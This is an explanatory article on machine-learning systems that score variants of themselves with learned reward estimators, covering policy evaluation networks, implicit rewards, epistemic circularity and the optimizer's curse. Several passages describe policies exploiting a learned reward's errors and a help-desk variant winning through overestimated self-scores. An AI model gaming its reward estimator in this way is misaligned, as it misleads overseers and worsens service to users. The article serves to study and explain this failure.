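# When a model scores alternative versions of itself with its own reward estimator

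## What does it mean for a model to score versions of itself?

A machine-learning system scores versions of itself when a learned part of it predicts how well altered copies would perform, and those predictions determine which copy is kept or what the system learns next. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. It is now used in robotics, in the training of language models and in programs that rewrite their own code. Most of its appeal is that a prediction takes far fewer resources than a trial. But the scorer is part of the system it scores, so its mistakes affect how that system changes.

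Take an assistant that answers questions at a software company's help desk. Its *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, by which it picks a reply to each customer. An engineer proposes three altered policies, or *variants*: one gives terser replies, one asks a clarifying question before answering, and one answers with more confidence. The company wants its customers' problems solved, so the share of problems that a policy really solves is its *true reward*. Nobody can read that number off the network. The assistant does, however, include a *reward estimator*, a component that has learned from past customer ratings to predict how much reward a reply or a whole policy would earn. A score that this estimator gives to the assistant's own replies or variants is a *self-score*. Some invented numbers:

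| Version | Self-score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Terse variant | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Clarifying variant | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Confident variant | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The system has only the self-scores to choose by, so it keeps the confident variant, which is the worst of the four. That variant's self-score exceeds its true reward by 0.16, and this gap is called its *overestimation*.

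Write θ for the weights of a policy, J(θ) for its true reward and Ĵ(θ) for its self-score. The loop then runs as follows.

1. Propose variants θ₁, …, θₖ of the current policy, by random changes, by small steps in a promising direction or by edits to the program.
2. Compute Ĵ for each variant.
3. Keep the variant with the highest Ĵ, or train the current policy towards it.
4. Start again from the new policy, with or without first running it and refitting the estimator to the results.

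At step 2, a variant can be just a list of numbers that nobody has loaded into a robot or released to customers. Designs differ most at step 4, where some measure every new policy before continuing and others repeat the loop hundreds of times between measurements.

A designer could skip the estimator and try every variant for real. At the help desk, that means weeks of customers dealing with untested software. The burden is greater in robotics, where each real-world trial takes a lot of time and manual work, as *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) notes. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) says that statistically meaningful measurements of multitask robots require hundreds of thousands of expensive trials. Some trials are also dangerous, which is a reason to test a robot's safety in simulation first. For language models,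 the scarce resource is human judgement. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) notes that expert labels are expensive and that human feedback may stop being informative once a model approaches human ability. But people who can no longer tell good work from better work will also struggle to check a model's score of itself.

### Three settings

The evidence on self-scores comes from three settings, and what receives the score differs between them.

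In reinforcement learning, researchers have built *policy evaluators*, which are learned functions that take a policy's weights or a sample of its behaviour and predict its return, the total reward it would collect over an episode. This prediction is a score for the whole variant. Most of this work uses simulated control tasks, and researchers use the return measured in the simulator in place of the true reward.

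Coding agents that edit themselves also choose among whole variants, which are modified copies of their own program. The score usually comes from running each copy on programming tasks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, and the later *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes another, which stores each copy's source code with its evaluation outcomes. A prediction of a copy's test result can be a self-score, but the test result itself is not.

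Language models that grade their own work score single outputs, not policies. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models that reason about sound, the model samples several lines of reasoning, and a copy of the model, prompted to act as a critic, compares them in pairs. Each line of reasoning gets a self-score equal to its average result against the others. Training adds that score, multiplied by a weight, to a separate reward for reaching the right outcome.

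Grading outputs nevertheless amounts to choosing a policy, and a short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) makes the link exact for a common form of training. There the new policy π maximises its expected reward R minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy π₀, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Setting the derivative to zero for each output y to a prompt x gives

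log π(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + R(y|x)/β + constant,

and therefore

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(y|x)/β).

The best new policy multiplies the old probability of each output by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose the help-desk assistant gives two replies equally often, its self-scores for them are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The first reply becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second, and its share of the pair rises from 50% to 88%. A reply that the old policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes ordinary policy-gradient training similarly, with the model sampling outputs that are already likely and the update re-weighting them according to reward. Self-graded training therefore selects among policies near the current one, and incorrect grades affect the next policy in the same way as correct ones.

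### Policy Evaluation Networks

Engineers have fitted simple models to approximate the results of expensive experiments since at least the 1950s. The version that takes neural-network policies as input dates from *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020). In reinforcement learning, an ordinary value function estimates the return that one policy will earn from each of many states, so the estimate goes out of date when the policy changes. The network in *Policy Evaluation Networks* instead takes the policy itself as input and predicts its expected return over a whole episode from the usual starting conditions.

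Feeding a policy into another neural network as a list of weights is awkward. The list is long, and it loses the dependencies between layers. It also makes policies that behave identically look different, since, as *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) explains, many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function once a network has a hidden layer. Harb and colleagues instead describe a policy by its actions. They feed it a small set of artificial inputs, called probe states, and join the resulting actions into one vector, the policy's *fingerprint*. At the help desk, this would mean giving every variant the same twenty test questions and using its replies as its description.

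The evaluator also learns which probe states to use. They begin as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the evaluator's other weights until the model's responses to them help predict return. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a teacher who works out both which questions to ask and how to mark the answers.

Fitting starts from real measurements. The experimenters generate many policies with random weights, run each for many episodes and sort its returns into bins of equal width. For every policy the network outputs a probability for each bin, and training minimises the divergence between those probabilities and the observed histogram. The predicted return is the average of the bins' midpoints, weighted by probability:

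Ĵ(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ(θ) mᵢ

Here pᵢ(θ) is the probability the network gives to bin i, and mᵢ is the midpoint of that bin.

Once the fit is done, the experimenters freeze the evaluator and turn it round. Every step from the policy's weights to the predicted return is differentiable, so calculus gives the small change in the weights that raises the prediction fastest:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η ∇Ĵ(θₜ)

where η sets the size of the step. Computing this direction requires no contact with the environment. Repeating the step a few hundred times leads to a policy that was not in the training data and that the evaluator rates highly.

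Harb and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem with two states and two actions, small enough to solve exactly. With only 20 training policies, gradient ascent through the learned evaluator took a noisier path than ascent along the exact gradient, but both reached the optimum. The two gradients differed mostly at the edges of the policy space.

Their next task was CartPole, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They ran 1,000 random policies for 100 episodes each and discarded every policy whose average return exceeded 30, out of a possible 100, so that the evaluator never saw a good one. Gradient ascent from five new random policies brought linear policies to a return of about 70. Policies with a hidden layer came close to the optimum from all five starting points when the evaluator used fingerprints of 20 probe states, but the method failed when it used the flattened list of weights.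 This is the clearest evidence in the paper that an evaluator can rank policies that are better than any it has learned from, at least on a task this simple.

The results on Swimmer, a simulated worm that moves by bending its joints, call for more caution. All five ascents ended above the published scores of three standard algorithms, and the best reached about 250. But Harb and colleagues point out that those algorithms discount future reward, which hurts them on this task. The evaluator also needed a million episodes, 500 for each of 2,000 policies.

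They also warned that ascent can carry a policy into regions where the evaluator had few training examples, and that a high prediction there is weak evidence of a high return. Their precautions were to keep several candidates going in parallel, limit the number of gradient steps and check periodically that performance is still rising. Their published algorithm is stricter. It runs the policy after every step, records the return and outputs the policy with the best measured return. The self-score is therefore used only to generate candidates, and the measured returns serve as an *independent evaluator* for choosing among them. An independent evaluator is a source of scores whose errors come only partly, or not at all, from the system under test.

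### Parameter-based value functions

Policy Evaluation Networks collected data once, fitted the evaluator once, and then improved the policy by gradient ascent on the predicted return. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) repeats these steps throughout training. In each round, the system runs a slightly perturbed copy of the current policy for an episode and stores the copy's weights with the return it earned. It then fits the evaluator to the stored pairs by squared error and takes many gradient steps on the policy to increase the predicted return. Because the next copy is made from the updated policy, the evaluator's predictions affect which data it is trained on next. On a one-dimensional control problem, the researchers could plot predicted return against actual return for every policy. Early in training the prediction was good only near the policies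 already tried, and after 1,000 episodes it was more accurate across the whole range.

"Parameter-Based Value Functions" gives the evaluator a policy's raw weights, θ, instead of a fingerprint of its behavior. The paper introduces three versions of the evaluator. V(θ) scores a policy from its usual starting conditions, V(s, θ) also takes a state, and Q(s, a, θ) takes a state and an action. The last two can learn from single time steps, without waiting for an episode to end.

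Two of their Swimmer experiments show how the method can succeed and how it can fail. In the first, they stopped training after 100,000 time steps, froze the evaluator and used it to train five new linear policies from scratch without running them. These policies averaged a return of 297, compared with 225 for the best policy seen during the original training. In the second, they used a fixed set of recorded data in which the best policy had a return of only 58. New policies trained through the evaluator reached 237 after 7,000 gradient updates, then degraded to 167. This fall would be expected if optimisation had pushed the policies outside the region the data covered. A limit on the number of updates would have caught it only if someone had also been measuring real returns.

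When the policies were deep networks instead of linear ones, training from scratch through a frozen evaluator worked similarly well only in the simplest environments. On Reacher, a task with a simulated arm, every version of the method failed, while a standard algorithm converged quickly. Faccio and colleagues attribute the general problem to dimensionality, because the more weights a policy has, the harder it is to learn a function over all of them.

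In 2022, Faccio, Ramesh, Harb and colleagues combined the continuous loop with fingerprints, so the evaluator could score policies with about 70,000 weights from their actions in 200 probe states. In one test, the policies were classifiers of handwritten digits, none more than 12% accurate, when guessing would give about 10%. The researchers fitted an evaluator to these classifiers and used it to optimize a new one, which reached around 65%. In another test, they used an evaluator trained only on neural networks for Swimmer to produce a linear policy. Its return was 345, compared with 360 for the best network in the evaluator's training data.

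The same 2022 paper gives a reason to be cautious about generalizing such results. A new policy came close to the best known behaviour on Swimmer after learning the right action in only three probe states, and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, after learning it in five. The paper concludes that some of the most popular benchmarks may require only a few crucial pairs of state and action, whereas three questions would not be enough to establish how an assistant treats its customers.

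### What has followed

For some years the method remained marginal in reinforcement learning. Bai, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* that a 2023 benchmark found the main variants uncompetitive with TD3, a standard algorithm, but they object that the comparison predates current training recipes. In *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) ran 4,096 simulations in parallel and clipped the policy's weights to stop them growing without limit. Their version was competitive with standard algorithms on a four-legged walking task. Raw weights worked better than probe states on that task, so it is not settled whether fingerprints are the better choice. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) instead describes a method that learns a compressed space of policies, where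 distance reflects difference in value, and searches that space by gradient.

Bai and colleagues also formalized the old precaution about step counts. Their algorithm fits the evaluator at a reference policy and tracks a quantity Δ, which measures how much the evaluator's error can grow as the policy moves away. The error in the gradient is at most proportional to Δ. When Δ passes 2, the algorithm makes the current policy the new reference and fits the evaluator again. The guarantee rests on the strong assumption that the evaluator is linear in suitable features. A neural-network version matched or beat well-tuned competing methods on all eight simulated dog and humanoid tasks they tried, though their main experiments do not isolate how much of that comes from giving the evaluator the policy as input.

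Robotics researchers have pursued the same goal differently, with evaluators that simulate the trial. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) presents a system that generates video of what would happen as a robot acts and has a vision-language model score the result. Its scores correlate with real-world tests at 0.989. These evaluators are separate from the policies they score, but they share the weakness that worried Harb and colleagues. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

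*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) also applies the approach to coding agents, scoring an agent's proposed edits to its own program before any of them runs. The predictor is a linear formula that uses the solve rate of the version being edited and eight numbers summarising the text of the edit. It was fitted to 96 edits with measured results. Its rankings correlate only weakly with the measured order, at between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. Even so, with GPT-4o the search ended with an agent that solved 87.0% of held-out problems on a coding benchmark, compared with 84.2% when the formula used only the solve rate and 81.2% for the starting agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full formula's advantage over the solve-rate-only version was 1.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Here too, the search uses the predictions only to choose which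 edit to try, and it selects the agent to return using measured results on a separate set of problems.

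## Why is such a score circular?

People who call a self-score circular may mean any of three things. The first is that an estimator's own scores can't show that the estimator is reliable. The second is that an estimator with the same weights or training data as the policy will tend to repeat the policy's mistakes. The third is that training on the scores changes the policy, so the estimator must then judge outputs unlike the ones it learned from.

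These problems can occur separately. Suppose the help desk buys its reward estimator from an outside firm, which built it from other companies' customer ratings. The estimator has little in common with the assistant, so it probably makes different mistakes. But nobody knows how reliable it is at this help desk, and training the assistant on its scores will still lead to replies unlike any in the estimator's training data. Or suppose the company uses the assistant's own estimator once, to choose between two variants, and then throws it away. Training can't distort later scores, but the estimator still shares the assistant's mistakes.

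### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Philosophers call the problem of self-certification *epistemic circularity*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston first used the term for arguments that defend a source of belief with premises from that same source.

The standard example is Jonathan Vogel's, from 2000. Roxanne's car has a working fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it works and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. In Barnett's version (*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, 2013), the gauge reads "full" on the first day, so Roxanne believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and notes another success. After ten days she concludes from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable. Most philosophers agree that she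 isn't entitled to this conclusion. A broken gauge would have produced the same record, because she checks each reading against a belief she formed from that reading.

An engineer would make Roxanne's mistake by scoring a thousand replies, assuming that every score is correct, and announcing that the estimator was right every time. Nobody would do this openly, but a company might train its assistant on self-scores, see the average self-score rise from 0.61 to 0.80, and report that the assistant had improved. That report uses the same reasoning, because the only evidence that the replies got better is the estimator's own output.

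Barnett calls Roxanne's procedure *bootstrapping* and distinguishes it from *self-verification*, which means asking a source directly whether it is reliable. For example, Raymond is visiting an island of knights, who always answer correctly, knaves, who always answer wrongly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", hears "yes" and believes it. Raymond is also reasoning in a circle, but the stranger could have answered "no", so a "yes" can carry a little information. Roxanne's method produces a favourable result whatever the gauge reads.

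Barnett works out how much. Carol knows that the islander in front of her is either a knight or a fool, with equal probability. A knight will certainly claim to be a knight, and a fool will do so half the time. After hearing the claim, she should put the probability of a knight at

(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2/3.

If the same islander says that someone else is a knight, and Carol was equally unsure about that person, she should believe the claim with probability 3/4. His claim about himself deserves less trust because a fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight, while a fool who is wrong about someone else may call a fool a knight or a knight a fool.

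The result is worse if the source might be systematically wrong. Suppose a source is equally likely to be right always, half the time or never, and it answers "yes" when asked whether it is always right. A source that is always right would give that answer, and so would one that is always wrong. The answer therefore makes the middle possibility less likely and the other two more likely by equal amounts, so the source's expected reliability stays at one half.

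Asking a model how accurate its own grades are is a case of self-verification. An engineer should take an unfavourable answer seriously. In Carol's example, a "no" would prove that the islander is a fool. A favourable answer should change the engineer's mind much less, and perhaps not at all if the estimator could be ranking replies backwards.

### Is every circle of this kind bad?

Richard Fumerton argued in 1995 that nobody can use perception to justify the reliability of perception, or memory to justify the reliability of memory. The general claim, which later writers call the "no self-support" principle, is that trusting a source can never justify believing that the source is reliable. If this is right, the scores a model gives to versions of itself, however many there are, provide no reason to trust the reward estimator that produced them.

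Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, defends this conclusion for arguments like Roxanne's. Crystal balls, tea leaves and gut feelings can have flawless records if they are checked only against themselves. Since many unreliable sources can pass this test, passing it is no reason to think a source reliable. Bondy adds that real drivers are seldom in Roxanne's position, because they see the needle fall as they drive and rise when they fill the tank. The help desk could run a similar check by deliberately breaking a variant so that it gives every customer the same sentence, then seeing whether its self-score falls.

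The main objection to the principle is that it seems to rule out too much. Alston argued that nobody can show sense perception to be reliable without relying on perception at some point. If people may trust a source only after establishing its reliability, they need a second source to establish it, and a third to establish the reliability of the second. They have finitely many sources, so eventually they either reuse one or stop at one that nobody has checked. Defenders of circular reasoning conclude that some of it must be legitimate, because otherwise nobody who thought about the matter would have any justified beliefs.

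Alston accepted that if perception is reliable, a circular argument from its record can justify trusting it. But he recognized that the same is true of a crystal ball, and said that such an argument offers "a stone instead of bread" to anyone trying to tell good sources from bad. Michael Bergmann argues more narrowly that circular support may be acceptable when nobody has reason to doubt the source, but cannot restore trust once a doubt has arisen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no completely satisfactory solution exists.

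Even so, this defence does little for self-scores. The sceptical argument is powerful because people cannot step outside perception and memory to check them, but the help desk can check its scores by telephoning customers. Barnett suggests that people may be entitled to trust their own faculties without prior evidence, but not an external source such as a gauge or a witness. A reward estimator is an external source for the engineers who choose between variants, so the defence does not cover it under this distinction either. Bergmann's condition is usually not met, because engineers know that learned estimators make errors and so have reason for doubt before they begin.

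Barnett's own answer is the most useful for deciding how much to trust a self-score. On this view, a source's testimony about itself has no special defect, and Roxanne's mistake is to believe an unchecked gauge about the fuel on the first day. Her confidence in each reading should equal the gauge's *expected reliability*, the average of its possible accuracies weighted by their probabilities. If a source is equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin toss, that average is 75%. Someone who believes each reading to that degree never gains confidence in the gauge just by reading it again.

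Suppose engineers test an estimator on pairs of variants whose true rewards they have measured, and it picks the better variant 80% of the time. They can then be about 80% confident in its choice on a new pair of the same kind. Collecting more judgments from the same estimator does not justify more confidence.

Random errors are a partial exception. Alvin Goldman pointed out that if vision were randomly unreliable, it would produce a mass of inconsistent beliefs, and people would notice. An engineer can likewise expose random errors in the estimator by scoring the same reply several times and comparing the scores. This test won't reveal a systematic mistake, because the estimator makes it every time.

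### Shared weights and shared mistakes

Even an estimator with a known error rate can be a poor check on a particular policy, because it matters which cases it gets wrong. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 replies, and 200 of them are wrong. Two estimators mark each reply as right or wrong, and both are 90% accurate. The first makes mistakes unrelated to the assistant's, so it approves 20 of the wrong replies and rejects 80 of the good ones. The second learned from the same data as the assistant, and it makes all 100 of its mistakes by approving wrong replies.

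| | Good replies approved | Wrong replies approved | Wrong share of approved replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Shared mistakes | 800 | 100 | 11.1% |

The second estimator approves five times as many wrong replies, but its overall accuracy doesn't show this. Such an overlap could easily arise at the help desk. Customers often rate a reply before they find out whether the advice worked, so confident replies get high ratings even when they are wrong. If the company trains both the policy and the estimator on those ratings, the policy learns to sound confident and the estimator learns to reward confidence.

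Shared weights can have the same effect. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually build a reward estimator from an existing language model. The network turns a prompt and a reply into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and a small added layer converts that list into a single score. If the shared network produces the same representation for a right reply and a wrong one, the added layer must give them the same score.

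But sharing a network does not make two estimators identical. Razin and colleagues compared this design, which they call an explicit reward model, with one that computes the score from the probabilities the language model assigns to a reply. They trained both kinds from the same starting models, on the same data, to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the accuracy of the probability-based ones fell to about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so they were ranking almost every pair backwards, like the source in Barnett's example that is always wrong. The two designs performed more similarly in more realistic tests, and the probability-based one did as well or better when the subject changed, such as from general chat to mathematics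 or code.

A policy and its estimator come from the same network, which is a reason to suspect that they share errors, but how much error they share has to be measured.

### Training changes what the estimator must judge

An estimator's average error depends on which outputs it scores. Suppose the help desk's estimator overrates confident replies by 0.16 and is accurate about all others. If 5% of the assistant's replies are confident, the average overestimation is 0.008, which is small enough to miss. The company then trains the assistant on these scores, without changing the estimator, until 90% of its replies are confident. The average overestimation is now 0.144.

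Designers of language models know this danger well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit that reward's errors, and says this is why training usually penalises moving away from a reference policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, adds that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. The Swimmer policies that improved and then got worse under a fixed evaluator had no such penalty keeping them near the recorded data.

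Using a separate grader does not remove this problem. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares language models trained on their own grades with models trained on an external reward model's scores. The external scores led to better results than the ordinary self-grading methods. But the external reward model was trained on outside preference data, not on the outputs the language models later produced during training, so it too was scoring replies of a kind it had not been trained on.

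Refitting the estimator on the new outputs can help, depending on where the new labels come from. Customer reports of which confident replies failed can correct the estimator's tendency to overrate such replies. But if the labels are the estimator's own scores, refitting trains it on more examples of the same error.

### A self-score that no variant can beat

In one case the circularity is exact, and a few lines of algebra prove it. The estimator in question is the policy's *implicit reward*, which is also the probability-based score that failed on paraphrases:

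r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y to a fixed prompt, and π_ref(y) is the same probability under a fixed reference policy. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes that the reference is usually the policy from which training started. The positive number β sets the scale, and the logarithms are natural. An answer has a positive implicit reward if the current policy gives it more often than the reference does, and a negative one if it gives it less often.

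This formula comes from solving the earlier re-weighting rule for the reward, with π_ref as the old policy, and dropping a constant that is the same for every answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular training method based on this step. The method fits a language model to human preferences without a separate reward model.

The derivation also needs an exact definition of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a variant π′ and the current policy π, it is

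KL(π′‖π) = Σ π′(y) log(π′(y)/π(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is the average, over answers drawn from π′, of the logarithm of how much more likely π′ is than π to give them. It equals zero when the two policies are identical and is positive otherwise. The proof uses the fact that log z is never greater than z − 1. Applied to z = π(y)/π′(y), this shows that −KL(π′‖π) is at most Σ (π(y) − π′(y)), which is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

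Now score a variant π′ in the usual way, by its expected reward minus β times its divergence from the reference, with the current policy's implicit reward as the estimator:

Score(π′) = Σ π′(y) r(y) − β KL(π′‖π_ref)

= β Σ π′(y) [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π′(y)/π_ref(y))]

= −β Σ π′(y) log(π′(y)/π(y))

= −β KL(π′‖π)

The reference policy cancels out, leaving only a penalty for differing from the current policy. The current policy therefore scores zero, and every variant that behaves differently scores less. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) states the equivalent fact that every policy is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward.

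Take a question with two possible answers, of which the second is correct. The current policy gives the first answer with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, so its true reward is 0.3. A variant with the probabilities reversed would be right 70% of the time. Its divergence from the current policy is

0.3 × log(0.3/0.7) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.3) = 0.4 × log(7/3) ≈ 0.34,

so it scores about 0.34β below the policy it should replace. The table adds some other variants. Its last column leaves out the KL penalty and assumes a uniform reference policy, one that gives each answer half the time.

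| Probabilities of the two answers | True reward | Self-score with penalty | Self-score without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 (current policy) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.08β |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.34β | −0.26β |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.12β | 0.25β |
| 1, 0 | 0 | −0.36β | 0.34β |
| 0, 1 | 1 | −1.20β | −0.51β |

With the penalty, the policy that is always right gets the lowest score in the table. The variant that is right 10% of the time scores higher than the one that is right 70% of the time, because it is closer to the current policy.

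The result is worse without the penalty. The first answer has a reward of β log(0.7/0.5), or 0.34β, and the second has β log(0.3/0.5), or −0.51β. A variant's score is the average of the two, weighted by how often it gives each answer, so the best-scoring variant gives the first answer every time. With a uniform reference, the implicit reward measures only how likely the policy already was to give an answer, so maximising it can make a policy that gave a wrong answer 70% of the time give it every time.

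### What the algebra depends on

Without the penalty, the outcome depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference gave the two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and training on human preferences then moved the policy to 0.7 and 0.3. The second answer, which is the correct one, is still less likely than the first, but it is three times as likely as before. Its implicit reward is therefore β log 3, or 1.10β, while the first answer's is −0.25β, so the best-scoring variant always gives the correct answer. The implicit reward measures what earlier training changed, and following it further helps if that change was in the right direction.

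The penalised result holds only if the designer keeps measuring the penalty from the same reference. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) proposes training a language model further on its own implicit reward. Such training can change the policy, for example by measuring the penalty from the current policy instead of the original reference. In the example with a uniform reference, the best new policy is then proportional to the square of the old one, and the share of the wrong first answer rises from 70% to 84%. A second round with the same reward, and the penalty measured from the latest policy, raises it to 93%. Neither round uses any information about which answer is correct.

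The result also applies to reward estimators unrelated to the policy's probabilities, even one from an outside firm. If training runs until the policy is the best possible one for some estimator under the usual penalty, the re-weighting rule holds exactly. The estimator's rewards then equal the policy's implicit rewards, apart from a constant for each prompt, and no variant can beat the policy on that estimator's penalised score. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, so the score can usually still improve. But once a policy has fully optimised an estimator, that estimator cannot be used to find a better one, and further progress has to come from new information.

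Yamashita and colleagues show one way to bring in that information while still using implicit rewards. Their method trains a model to write programs and uses automatic tests to rank them. One program ranks above another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more, so a program that passes tests one and two ranks above one that passes only test one. The implicit rewards of the two programs determine the probability the model assigns to the correct ranking, and training updates the policy to raise that probability. Because the tests correct the implicit reward, its agreement with itself never counts as evidence.

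### Methods that recommend themselves

The philosopher David Lewis described a similar problem in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a rule for turning evidence into degrees of belief, and a person choosing one would want the most accurate. But estimating a method's accuracy requires an inductive method. Lewis compares this to choosing a consumer magazine when each magazine ranks consumer magazines. Readers cannot use the rankings to pick a magazine until they have already picked one to trust.

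Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He concludes that immodesty is necessary for stable trust but not sufficient. Anyone who trusts a method that rates a rival as more accurate should accept that estimate and switch to the rival. But an immodest method can still be bad, since a fortune-teller can look into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable and see the answer "Yes".

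This requirement excludes none of the methods in a family due to Rudolf Carnap, although an earlier result suggested that it could select one. The methods predict from the frequencies in a sample after adding a number λ of imaginary observations spread evenly over the possible kinds. A larger λ makes the predictions more cautious. Lewis proved that, on one measure of accuracy, exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given evidence. Unfortunately, it is sometimes the method with λ = 0, which after a single observation gives probability 1 to the next object being of the same kind. Three years later, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974) reported Stephen Spielman's proof that, with a correction to how methods estimate accuracy, every method in the family is immodest on any evidence.

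When a policy is scored by its own implicit reward, it gets the highest penalised score whether it is right 30% or 99% of the time. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) imagines a similar case, in which a magazine ranks itself first and a reader complains that it must be making an exception for itself. But a magazine that told its readers to follow a rival would be giving inconsistent advice whenever the two disagreed about toasters, so its ranking itself first is not evidence of either vanity or quality.

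Most estimators in use are not immodest in this way. The help desk's estimator scores the confident variant at 0.74 and the current policy at 0.61, so the loop replaces the policy. Under Lewis's argument, someone who trusts this estimator should make the switch. But the argument gives no reason to trust the estimator, and the confident variant is in fact worse.

### When the grader knows more than the policy uses

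The exact result concerns the implicit reward, or an estimator that the policy has fully optimised. It does not rule out a model recognising an answer better than the one it would give. A separate grading step is a different computation, in which the model can read a finished answer, work through it again and judge it using information it did not use when writing.

Even an implicit reward can contain knowledge that never appears in the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be extremely hard to find. They trained a small language model to prefer correct routes to incorrect ones. Its implicit reward scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of pairs from networks it had not seen, but the model produced no correct routes when asked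 to generate them.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct route once in a million attempts, and training makes correct routes ten times as likely. The model still produces one only once in 100,000 attempts, so an ordinary test will probably find none. But each correct route now has an implicit reward of β log 10, or 2.3β, while incorrect routes stay close to zero. If another program proposes routes, ranking them by this score will put any correct ones first.

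The penalised score of whole policies does not reflect that knowledge. A variant that gave only correct routes, in the same relative proportions as the current policy, would score −β log 100,000, or about −11.5β, because it would be so far from the current policy. Whether a self-score can help find something better therefore depends partly on how the designer uses it and partly on what the estimator has learned from outside the loop. In this experiment, the researchers had supplied pairs of routes already labelled correct and incorrect.

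## Why does the best-scoring version look better than it is?

The help desk's estimator overrated the confident variant because it consistently overrated confident replies. But even if each score is right on average, picking the highest of many imperfect scores can make the winner look better than it is.

Random error raises some variants' scores and lowers others. A variant is more likely to win if its error is positive, so the winning score tends to be too high. Decision analysts now call this effect the "optimizer's curse", the name Smith and Winkler (2006) gave it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call it *maximisation bias*. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, notes that researchers have rediscovered it several times, and relates it to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overvalued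 the prize most.

The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let k be the variant with the highest self-score and m the variant with the highest true reward. Then Ĵ(k) is at least Ĵ(m), because k won, and J(k) is at most J(m), because m is the best. Subtracting gives

Ĵ(k) − J(k) ≥ Ĵ(m) − J(m).

The left side is the winner's overestimation, and the right side is the error in one fixed variant's score. If scores are unbiased, that error averages zero, so the winner's overestimation averages zero or more. In Van Hasselt's version of the theorem, the overestimation averages exactly zero only if every variant that is truly best always gets the top score.

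Smith and Winkler illustrate this with three options that are all worth exactly zero, scored with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options really differ. With true values one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, although the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) gives these last two figures in place of 0.22 and 0.05, which came from a faulty simulation.

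### A hundred equally good variants

Suppose the help desk's engineers generate 100 variants that each solve 60% of customers' problems. The estimator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the scores are within 5 points of 60%.

The largest of the 100 errors is below some level x only if all 100 are. If F(x) is the probability that a single error is below x, the probability that all of them are is F(x)¹⁰⁰. This equals one half when F(x) is about 0.993, so for this distribution the median of the largest error is 12.3 points. Its average is slightly higher, at 12.5 points. The engineers will therefore typically see a winner with a self-score of about 72.5%, but after release it will solve 60% of problems, like all the others.

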